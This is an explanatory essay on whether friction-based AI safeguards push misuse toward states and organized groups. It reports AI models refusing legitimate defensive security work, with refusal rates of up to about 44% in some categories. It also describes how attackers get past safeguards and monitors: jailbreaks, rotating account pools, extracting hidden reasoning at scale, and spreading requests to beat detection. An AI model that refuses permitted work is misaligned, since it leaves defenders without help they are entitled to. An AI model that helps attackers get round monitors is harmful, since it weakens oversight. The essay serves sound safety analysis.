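# Do friction-based AI safeguards shift misuse toward well-resourced actors?

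## What friction-based safeguards are and whom they face

Friction-based safeguards make misusing an artificial intelligence (AI) model take more time, money or skill, or carry more risk of exposure, without making misuse impossible. Misuse means deliberately using a model to cause harm, for example to write malware or plan an attack with a pathogen. To add friction, AI companies refuse suspicious requests, slow answers down, close accounts, ask for identity documents and charge for use. Someone with little money and no training may give up after a few obstacles, while an intelligence service can put staff on the problem for months. Well-resourced actors are state services and organized groups with the staff, money and time for a long effort. The question is whether friction shifts misuse toward them, and whether such a shift would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe.

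The question has become pressing because companies now rely on these safeguards to offer very capable models to the public. In June 2026 the US company Anthropic released one model in two versions. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity, and Fable 5, with strict safeguards, went to everybody else. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards prevent ordinary customers from using those abilities. The company thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. It says that its defences make successful attacks on the safeguards "very costly and high-effort to produce", but does not specify which attackers this applies to.

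### Taking an ability away and raising its price

Friction-based safeguards leave a model's dangerous abilities in place and put obstacles in front of them. Other measures remove the ability or withhold the model from the public. A model that never learned to design toxins cannot help anyone design one, and outsiders cannot use a model kept inside the company unless someone steals it.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) distinguish two arguments a developer can make. If the model without safeguards gives no meaningful help toward large-scale harm, the developer can argue from the model's inability. If the model does help, the developer has to show that its safeguards take enough effort to evade that they deter attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring that effort by paying testers to get past the safeguards and timing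 them. The time or money an attacker spends getting past the safeguards is the evasion cost.

Developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests, and many add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those that look harmful. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless content. Anthropic therefore sets them to block some requests that are probably innocent, a "safety margin" that catches more of the harmful ones but annoys honest users.

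A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by what they unlock: a minor one reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues define "universal" more strictly. The technique must turn any question into one that the model answers as fully as it would without safeguards, and it must run automatically or take a person no real effort. An attacker who has only narrow jailbreaks must work to find another for each new kind of request, whereas someone with a universal jailbreak does that work once and can reuse the jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

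Expert testers have generally been able to get past these safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. However, for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

These safeguards depend on a company controlling access to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the files and run them, so its maker can no longer enforce safeguards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that after release the maker cannot update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or shut the system down, and that users can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Some friction may still remain. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*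 (Commey, 2026), which models release decisions mathematically, assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove the default safeguards but allows that the defaults still deter casual misuse.

### The kinds of friction

The simplest kind of friction is financial. When Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 in July 2026, most paying subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it for the first week, and after that needed usage credits. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before any answer appears, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers the newer Fable 5.2 as well. The stated aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Requests that the cybersecurity classifier stops at the same point are free, because Anthropic bills only in the categories where it wrongly blocks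 the fewest people. The charge is small for one refused prompt but adds up for someone who sends thousands of variations to see which gets through.

OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company may delay an answer while it runs further checks on a user who seems to be breaking its rules, and that no answer appears if the check fails. In mid-2026, OpenAI expanded these checks for some of its GPT-5.6 models. An account that sent many risky-looking biology or cybersecurity requests could face the extra checks on every request, including those about other subjects, and new risky activity prolonged the slowdown. Users in a hurry could retry with a faster, less capable model.

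Users can try again after a request is blocked. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises them to ask a narrower question with fewer procedural details, but warns that rewording does not change what the company allows. Honest users face this friction too, sometimes over harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered Fable 5's safeguards.

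Downgrading a request to a weaker model is also a form of friction. When a classifier flags a request to a Fable model, Anthropic can pass it to an older or weaker model (Opus 5 for biology, Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity). The user still gets help unless the weaker model's own safeguards block the request. An attacker loses the difference in capability between the two models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies this by arguing that Opus 5 cannot help a malicious user as much.

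A banned attacker can lose everything they have built up in an account. If an organization's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly cross OpenAI's risk thresholds, OpenAI warns the organization and ends its access if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. It can also cut off a single end user of a third-party application. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary suspensions, with a seven-day period, for models such as GPT-6 Cyber, which the company rates "Critical", the highest level on its scale of dangerous capability.

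Identity checks add little delay, but they reveal who the user is, which could be very serious for someone planning a crime under their own name. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and the process typically takes under five minutes. Companies also use identity checks to lower friction for people they trust. Under vetted access, a developer checks a user's identity and purpose and then relaxes its restrictions. For individual applicants to Daybreak, its programme for cybersecurity work, OpenAI looks at hardware security keys as well as identity verification, and its approval covers a particular person or service and a particular project.

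The effect of a ban depends on how much a replacement account costs. *Identity Amortization* (2026), an analysis of attackers who operate many identities at once, separates costs that must be paid for each identity from costs that identities can share. If one phone number supports several accounts, raising the price of phone numbers burdens someone with one account more than someone with ten. Waiting time has a similar weakness. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) studies a different problem, floods of AI-written submissions, and examines a rule that requires a period of identity-verified human waiting time for each submission. The rule deters mass submissions of low value, but a rich submitter can still get valuable ones through by paying people to wait.

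### Four classes of attacker

RAND, a US research organization, grades attackers by the largest operation they can mount. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use five levels, of which the top two both describe states. Merging those two leaves four classes:

| Class | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | One, with limited experience | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
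| Skilled individuals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Organized criminal groups | About ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| States | 100 to 1,000 specialists | One year to several | $10 million to $1 billion |

The last two rows cover well-resourced actors. RAND puts rich terrorist organizations, industrial spies, and disloyal employees on the same level as the criminal groups. The disloyal employees have little money but extensive access.

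These figures describe attempts to steal AI companies' secrets and do not carry over neatly to other harms. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as a person with little or no experience in the field of harm and less than $30,000, which is three times what RAND allows a professional hacker. The companies' own labels are looser still. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' published safety policies and found that some used "low skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining either term, while others named no actor at all. OpenAI uses "novice" for someone with a basic relevant technical background. Whether safeguards stop novices can therefore depend on which company's definition is used.

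The classes also don't show that expertise in the field of harm, skill with AI models, money and patience are separate resources. An experienced virologist may be bad at jailbreaking, for example, and someone who is good at it may be unable to tell a sound laboratory protocol from a useless one. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity scores the two kinds of expertise on separate axes, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. One axis measures uplift, which is how much more harm an attacker can do with the model than without it, and takes into account whether the output would help hacking experts or only beginners. Another measures how much skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.

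Two of Zhang's invented profiles show that whether friction stops an attacker depends on which resource it uses up, not only on how strong the attacker is overall. One is a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology, the use of a university laboratory, less than $1,000, several months to spare and little experience of AI beyond consumer chatbots. The other is a criminal gang of five with at least $50,000 and a good command of AI tools, but little knowledge of its target and at most a week to act. A seven-day suspension could take up all the gang's time unless it had bought spare accounts, while the researcher could wait it out. A fee on every refused request would hardly affect the gang, but the researcher might run out of money.

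### Three meanings of "shift"

The claim that friction shifts misuse toward well-resourced actors can mean three things. The first is a share effect, in which these actors account for a larger proportion of misuse because others dropped out. The second is an absolute increase in the misuse they commit. The third is displacement, in which misuse moves to another actor, model or method instead of stopping. People who argue about friction often switch between these meanings.

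Suppose, as a made-up example, that attackers try to misuse a model without safeguards 100 times a year, with 90 attempts by novices and 10 by well-resourced actors. The developer then adds friction, and 80 of the novices' attempts and one of the well-resourced actors' attempts no longer take place on that model. In the middle column of the table, all 81 of those attempts stop, while in the last column, 30 of the novices' attempts move to an open-weight model.

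| | No friction | Friction, no displacement | Friction, some displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, on the guarded model | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Well-resourced actors, on the guarded model | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Novices, on an open-weight model | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All attempts | 100 | 19 | 49 |
| Share from well-resourced actors | 10% | 47% | 18% |

Without displacement, well-resourced actors' share of attempts rises from 10% to 47%, while the number of their attempts falls from ten to nine. If friction worked well against everyone else, states and gangs would make up a high share of the remaining attackers, so a high share does not by itself show that anything has got worse.

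An absolute rise in misuse by well-resourced actors needs a further cause, and whether there is one depends on the comparison. If the comparison is with the same model without safeguards, friction gives a state no new ability, though it could still help the state indirectly by slowing down the people who defend against it. The answer may be different if the comparison is with never releasing the model. If a developer releases a stronger model because it trusts its safeguards, actors who can get past them gain a capability they would otherwise have had to find elsewhere. How much they gain depends on their alternatives. In Commey's model, withholding an AI model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable capability.

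Displacement changes both the total amount of misuse and well-resourced actors' share of it. In the last column, misuse falls by half instead of four fifths. The developer would see only 19 of the remaining 49 attempts, and well-resourced actors would make almost half of those 19, compared with 18% of all 49. The 30 displaced attempts are as dangerous as before if the substitute is good enough, which it sometimes is. When researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to point out software flaws despite its safeguards, Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws.

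## The view that friction removes the attackers who matter most

Far more people might want to cause mass harm than know how to. Supporters of friction think AI raises the risk of catastrophe mainly by giving would-be attackers the expertise they lack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to start an epidemic and ten of them have the training. A model that doubled those ten people's chances of success would add as much danger as ten more experts, while a model that brought 1% of the others up to their level would add about a hundred experts. If the real numbers are similar, a safeguard that stops novices removes most of the added danger, even if every expert gets past it.

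OpenAI has described the problem in similar terms. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), the company expected its models to offer "novice uplift" soon, though not necessarily to create new types of bioweapon. The UK AI Security Institute has measured such gains by asking non-experts to write laboratory protocols for viral recovery. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. In its internal studies, novices with a model's help could also succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

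Supporters also think that novices are hard to deter with threats but give up easily. Governments can threaten one another with retaliation, but threats mean little to a lone person who acts on impulse or expects to die in the attack. That person may still lose interest after a week of refused requests, a closed account and a demand for a passport. If so, even modest friction would stop most attempts, including those by people who do not fear prison. The institute's studies do not settle this claim about motivation, because they measured what novices could do, not how soon they would give up.

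### Whose gains the companies count

AI companies publish frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. For weapons, the decision usually depends on whom the model would help. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of weapon and use them with potentially catastrophic results. The upper threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people in the world share. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs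 from top programmes.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks if it goes to "low to medium resourced actors" and increases the harm expected at a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for significant but not severe harm, and this level also refers only to low to medium resourced actors. The framework's threshold for cyberattacks does not specify a type of attacker.

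OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a Critical model it requires safeguards during development as well. In the April 2025 wording, reproduced in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in biology or chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Help for experts does not count toward this threshold, although OpenAI knows that experts could benefit too. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions highly skilled actors alongside people with minimal expertise, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports that the company named "expert enhancement" as one of two main ways to misuse its ChatGPT Agent for biological threats.

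| Weapons threshold | Whose gains count | Whose gains do not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Experts and state programmes |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-funded teams without a world-leading specialist | Teams that already have one |
| Google, both levels | Low to medium resourced actors | Highly resourced actors |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Experts |

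The attackers in the last column still face the safeguards, because a classifier screens everyone's requests once a company installs it. But those attackers' gains don't require the company to install one. The standard of proof can also be lower for them. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their models do not much raise the risk of a catastrophe caused by one person or a fairly small group, but this test does not cover larger organizations.

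Anthropic gave its reasons most clearly in May 2025, when it decided that its security standard for such models need not stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a state. Its weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. The company argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this, and that the few employees capable of stealing a model made little difference to the risk. Google similarly reasons that the actors who would gain most from using its models for weapons are unlikely to be able to steal one, at least at the level of RAND's organized criminal groups.

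### Catching attackers before they have enough help

Expert testers keep getting past safeguards, so anyone defending the frameworks needs some reason to expect that novices will fail. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, by the US AI safety organization Redwood Research, offers one. It was written when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, and assumes that future models might be just as easy to jailbreak. It argues that a company could still prevent catastrophic misuse by catching attackers before they get enough help.

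The argument depends on what the attackers need. Redwood imagines a small group of would-be bioterrorists, perhaps like the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, that lacks top experts and would normally get stuck. In this scenario, a model gives them the many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. Redwood assumes this takes at least hundreds of requests, possibly thousands.

The company would first remove biology data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from the training of its general model. People who need help with biology would use a separate model. To get access, they would submit a passport or similar document and pay perhaps five times the normal price. The identity check makes it hard to hold several accounts and exposes the user to prosecution. The higher price discourages unnecessary use and pays for the other checks.

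Several AI monitors would then check for signs of bioterrorism or jailbreaking. Some might receive only the request and others only the answer, or a paraphrase of either, so that one trick is unlikely to get past them all. Human experts would read the most suspicious exchanges. The company would permanently ban anyone who tried to jailbreak the model and refer suspected bioterrorists to the FBI. The plan includes training the model to refuse, but Redwood does not consider this essential.

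These monitors can miss most dangerous requests and still catch nearly every attacker. In Redwood's example, the human experts have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. A competent attacker's dangerous request has a 5% chance of being among them, and the attack takes 100 such requests. If each request carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of catching the attacker within *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which comes to 99.4%. The same formula gives much worse results for attacks that take fewer requests:

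| Dangerous requests needed | Chance of catching the attacker at 5% per request | Detection rate per request needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |

Redwood considers the possibility that many people will try. If 200 attackers each have a 0.6% chance of finishing, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. Redwood therefore proposes that the company act on the first signs of serious misuse. If the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build bioweapons with the company's models, the company would have to shut down the biology service or make its checks substantially more reliable. This could work if attackers come one after another, but it is less reassuring if many start in the same month.

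The assumption of independent risks matters more. An attacker who finds a way to write requests that no monitor recognizes can use it a hundred times with no more risk than using it once. If one attacker in twenty has such a method, the company cannot catch more than about 95% of attackers, however many requests they need. Redwood accepts that its plan fails against someone who can consistently fool both the model and the monitors, but hopes that bans will leave attackers too few tries to learn how. It proposes a test in which biologists and AI experts attempt about 50 varied bioterrorism requests. The plan passes if the testers are very likely to be caught, even though they may practise beforehand on an imitation of the system built from open-source models. A state or a rich group could also practise this way, but a novice probably could not build the imitation.

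Detection also has to end the attack. At a 5% detection rate, an attacker who spreads 100 requests across accounts in other people's names would lose about five accounts on average, and could then complete the attack with the rest. Redwood suggests also banning a banned user's close associates, but a gang that buys identities from strangers would escape those bans.

Redwood applies a looser standard to cybercrime. Thousands of people already hack for pay, so it expects a model to do damage mainly by making their labour a little cheaper with each request. It estimates that a company might only have to keep cybercrime requests below 100,000 to keep the damage below $100 million, or $1,000 per request. Redwood would therefore accept weaker checks, and might require identity documents only once estimated damage passed a threshold.

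This estimate is less reliable now, because Redwood made it on the condition that models were not "massively superhuman" at hacking, and Mythos 5 already surpasses nearly all human experts. A single instruction can also start a long task. The UK AI Security Institute found that between early 2023 and mid-2025, the cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction grew from under ten minutes to over an hour, measured by the time a human expert would need. Monitors can inspect the steps of such a task as well as the instruction, so an attacker who types little does not necessarily escape notice. But the company has to stop the task while it is running, and a human review the next day would come too late.

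### When one answer is enough

Redwood says in a footnote that some attackers might need only 1 to 30 requests. A model could give an attacker one exceptionally good idea or, like a much better search engine, point them to the ideal source. Redwood doubts that this would help bioterrorists much, but says the disagreement "might be a crux".

Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether a model's help builds up over many exchanges, as Redwood suggests. In the UK AI Security Institute's studies, novices who interacted more with the model during an experiment were more likely to succeed, although the more able or more motivated participants may have asked more questions. But a model can write a detailed protocol within seconds, while a human expert needs several hours. An attacker may therefore get the whole plan in one answer and need further help only when the experiment goes wrong.

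Novices are likely to need repeated help. They have to ask what a contaminated dish looks like or why a step failed, and each question gives monitors another chance to detect them. A trained microbiologist can solve most such problems alone and may ask only for the idea they are missing. Monitoring that relies on repeated requests therefore works best against novices, whom supporters of friction most want to stop, and worst against experts.

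The time an attack takes matters as well as the number of requests. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025), the head of the UK institute's safeguards team, thought it would probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever. He considered it more practical to make lasting access difficult by finding each new jailbreak and quickly training the model to resist it. Someone who needs the model's help for two months must then find a new jailbreak whenever the old one stops working, while someone who needs it for an afternoon has to find only one. Anthropic likewise wants developers to show that their safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent".

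All of this assumes that attackers cannot switch to a model without these safeguards. Redwood says its approach does nothing against the misuse of open-source models, and that, at least until other defences were strong enough, developers would have to prevent models from becoming open-source if they made bioweapons much easier to build.

### Buying time

The UK AI Security Institute thinks strong safeguards are worthwhile even if open models eventually catch up. Better algorithms and cheaper computing have steadily cut the cost of building a model with any given ability, so somebody will probably offer that ability without safeguards eventually. Strong safeguards on the most capable and most widely used models delay when malicious uses become cheap and widely accessible. The institute uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when defenders know of or anticipate an ability and when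 malicious actors can use it in practice.

Suppose a company releases a model with a dangerous ability in January, and an equally capable open-weight model follows in July. If the first model's safeguards hold against novices, those novices have to wait until July to use an ability they could otherwise have used from January. Defenders then have six months to repair software, stock medicines or write rules, and longer if they saw the ability coming. In December 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones, and said that the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. If an attacker is willing to switch to an open model, safeguards on closed models cannot delay the attacker for much longer than that gap.

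Davies said the aim was to keep defensive use ahead of malicious use and give society time "to brace for impact". Safeguards achieve only part of this, so he also wanted defenders to get access to new abilities sooner, with little inconvenience to users. Some companies have since tried to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* describes Rosalind Biodefense, a programme announced in May 2026 to help trusted developers build tools against biological threats and pandemics. OpenAI says it created the programme because societies need to strengthen their resilience faster than AI increases the risk.

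A company can also lengthen the buffer by withholding a model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Google decided to withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. Withholding a model delays experts as well as novices, which friction might not do, but it also denies the model to honest users who could have tolerated a few wrongly blocked requests.

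A buffer of a few months helps defenders more in some fields than in others. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, though its customers may take longer to install the repair. A new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute. Google makes a similar distinction in deciding how well to protect its models from theft. It expects automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm from a stolen hacking model, but warns that defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats are difficult to build. Supporters of friction therefore have their strongest argument about the number of novices in biology, the field where defenders would find the extra time hardest to use.

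### The reply about states

Critics object that friction does not stop states. Supporters can answer that safeguards on public models were never the right tool for stopping them. A government with a weapons programme can hire specialists and equip laboratories, so a chatbot's advice on known weapons adds little. Other governments can also threaten it with sanctions or retaliation, which would be useless against an unknown individual. If friction stops most novices, states' share of misuse rises only because total misuse falls.

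The companies come closest to this reply when they explain why they do not protect every model against theft by states. Google acknowledges that well-resourced state actors might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends security designed against well-resourced non-state groups, because it thinks that society can adapt and that stronger security would slow innovation. Google is accepting some risk from states rather than claiming that they would gain nothing.

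For more advanced abilities, Anthropic does expect safeguards to work against powerful attackers. Once a model could help a well-funded team develop new weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide safeguards strong enough that "even well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. For models that could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself, the recommendation explicitly includes users backed by top-tier states. Anthropic does not promise to meet either standard if its competitors do not. For new weapons, it commits to applying protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of requests.

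Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February 2026, of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The company thought this could help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors" with large teams working to break its safeguards. In October it announced that an automated system had met the goal, after comparing it with reward programmes for its biological weapons classifiers. Matching hundreds of outside testers is a demanding benchmark, but it doesn't show that the system would find everything a state team could find by working in secret for a year.

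The strength of the reply about states therefore depends on what the model can do. The reply is persuasive if a state programme could already build the weapon, since friction then withholds help mainly from people who could not build it on their own. It is much weaker if even a rich programme could not develop the weapon without the model, because that programme would have a strong reason to get past the safeguards and the money to keep trying.

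## The view that friction leaves the most dangerous attackers and burdens defenders

Critics argue that friction does not stop well-resourced attackers. A state or a large organization can assign staff to rewrite refused prompts, buy new accounts to replace banned ones, supply false identities and wait out suspensions, and it will do so if the model's help is valuable enough. The same safeguards obstruct security professionals, who ask many of the questions that hackers ask but cannot break the rules to get answers. Critics therefore think friction could raise the risk of catastrophe even while it reduces the number of attackers, because the most capable ones remain and the people defending against them have worse tools.

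### Exits that money can buy

The best-documented cases involve commerce rather than weapons. In distillation, a developer collects a capable model's answers to a great many questions and trains another model to imitate them. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes seven Chinese companies that did it covertly with Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. For five of them it published the scale:

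| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

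When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the company quickly moved its traffic to the second. Alibaba lost some accounts and a little time to a ban that might have ended a novice's project. Needing many attempts was no great obstacle either. One company, which Anthropic does not name, sent over twelve thousand requests, each with a different technique for making Claude reveal the reasoning that precedes its answers. This reasoning is especially useful for training. Most attempts failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

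AI companies have responded with friction aimed at distillation. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of linked accounts a week, so that copiers get less material, more slowly and at a higher price. According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If real attacks succeeded at the lower rate, twelve thousand attempts would still produce about 24 successes, and one reliable technique may be enough.

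Once an organization has its own copy of a model, the original developer can no longer add friction. Anthropic found that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. It also found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

Novices cannot take this route themselves. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. Even $5.6 million is far beyond RAND's budgets for novices and criminal gangs, though a state could easily afford it. Retraining an existing open-weight model would cost less, so some gangs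 might manage that. If a company publishes the weights of its distilled model, novices can download it, and this route is no longer limited to well-funded actors.

One of Anthropic's cases is evidence against the critics' view. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards spoiled its results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another US company's leading model, expressly because they thought those had weaker safeguards. Friction therefore stopped a well-resourced company on one model but shifted its effort to others. Fable's cyber safeguards also did not prevent all copying. The US agencies report that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, in a campaign that also sought software engineering and mathematical skills. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which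 the general public could not use.

These accounts come mostly from the Chinese companies' competitors. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, and the US agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. However, Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of a similar campaign to people associated with Moonshot. The cases are good evidence of how much friction a large organization can withstand. They are weaker evidence of how much a weapons programme would be willing to withstand, since an AI company can sell a copied model.

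### False reassurance

Critics also worry that safeguards make people feel safer than they are. A company might release a stronger model, or a government might put off paying for other defences, because tests show the model refusing nearly every harmful request. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* calls all attempts at control "futile", including blocked queries, restricted user lists and export controls. Most of these controls apply in only some countries, and most do not affect models that people run on their own computers. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* accepts that refusals exist for a good reason, but argues that blanket refusals stop "little determined offense while reliably obstructing defense".

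Anthropic's biology cases show how a safeguard can work as designed and still miss state-backed work. The company designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. Researchers in two state-supported programmes used Claude to study and redesign toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and the classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic banned their accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for the toxin work. It does not consider these cases evidence of an imminent threat. Even so, an outsider could not have learned about them from a high block rate on questions about known weapons.

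It is harder to show that safeguards make anyone complacent. Anthropic drew the opposite lesson from these cases, concluding that a classifier cannot reliably judge a user's intentions in highly technical fields and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

### Attackers who disappear from view

A company can learn about attackers by watching how they use its model. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. One toxin researcher had written quarterly progress reports with Claude's help. If friction pushes such users to a model on their own computers, the company loses this information and could no longer use it to warn governments.

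The attackers most worth watching may already be using open-weight models. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams can monitor and block them there and open-weight models are only a few months behind. He would make advanced cybersecurity abilities widely available in closed models, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly.

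Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, which inadvertently let Anthropic see activity it normally misses. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, drawn from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another was handling data from a Russian government agency associated with the defence ministry. Both customers thought they were using a Chinese model, so Anthropic would not have seen their requests without the relay.

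But watching an attacker is useful only if someone steps in before the attacker has enough help. Blocking the attacker's requests withholds that help but loses some information. How much is lost depends on the kind of friction. When Zhipu's employees gave up on Fable and moved to Opus 4.6, Anthropic could still observe them because Opus is also its model. Downgrading a suspicious user to a weaker model therefore preserves more visibility than banning them or demanding a passport, either of which may make the user leave altogether.

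### What honest defenders lose

Security professionals study malware, test whether a published attack would work on their own systems, and break into networks with the owner's permission. Their requests to a model can be identical to an attacker's. If the model refuses, an attacker can use a stolen account or an open-weight model with its refusals removed. A bank's security team will not use a stolen account, and may need the bank's permission to run the open-weight model.

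*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. Its 2,390 requests were all legitimate, as they came from a US college competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about strengthening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none about analysing logs.

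Students who said they had permission were refused more often. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed these statements from the same tasks, refusals fell to 13.7%, so the statements themselves caused some of the refusals, perhaps because the models had learned that attackers often claim to be authorized. Students may also have mentioned permission mainly when they wanted something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference.

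The study probably overstates outright refusals, since it also counted deflections and answers too vague to act on, and its models are old. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to only 1.5% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, while a version for vetted defenders, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95%. The requests included ways to bypass a login or chain several exploits together. An honest professional without special access therefore has to do without nearly all of this help. Attackers want it too, so the 98.5% of requests that Sol didn't respond to can't be treated as the share of work wrongly blocked.

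Even a classifier with a low error rate can block many honest users, because they far outnumber attackers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000 honest security requests for every malicious one. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of honest requests would block ten of them for each malicious request it could stop. Most of those ten blocks may delay users by only a few minutes, whereas the malicious request could lead to a serious attack, so the ratio alone does not show whether the classifier is worthwhile.

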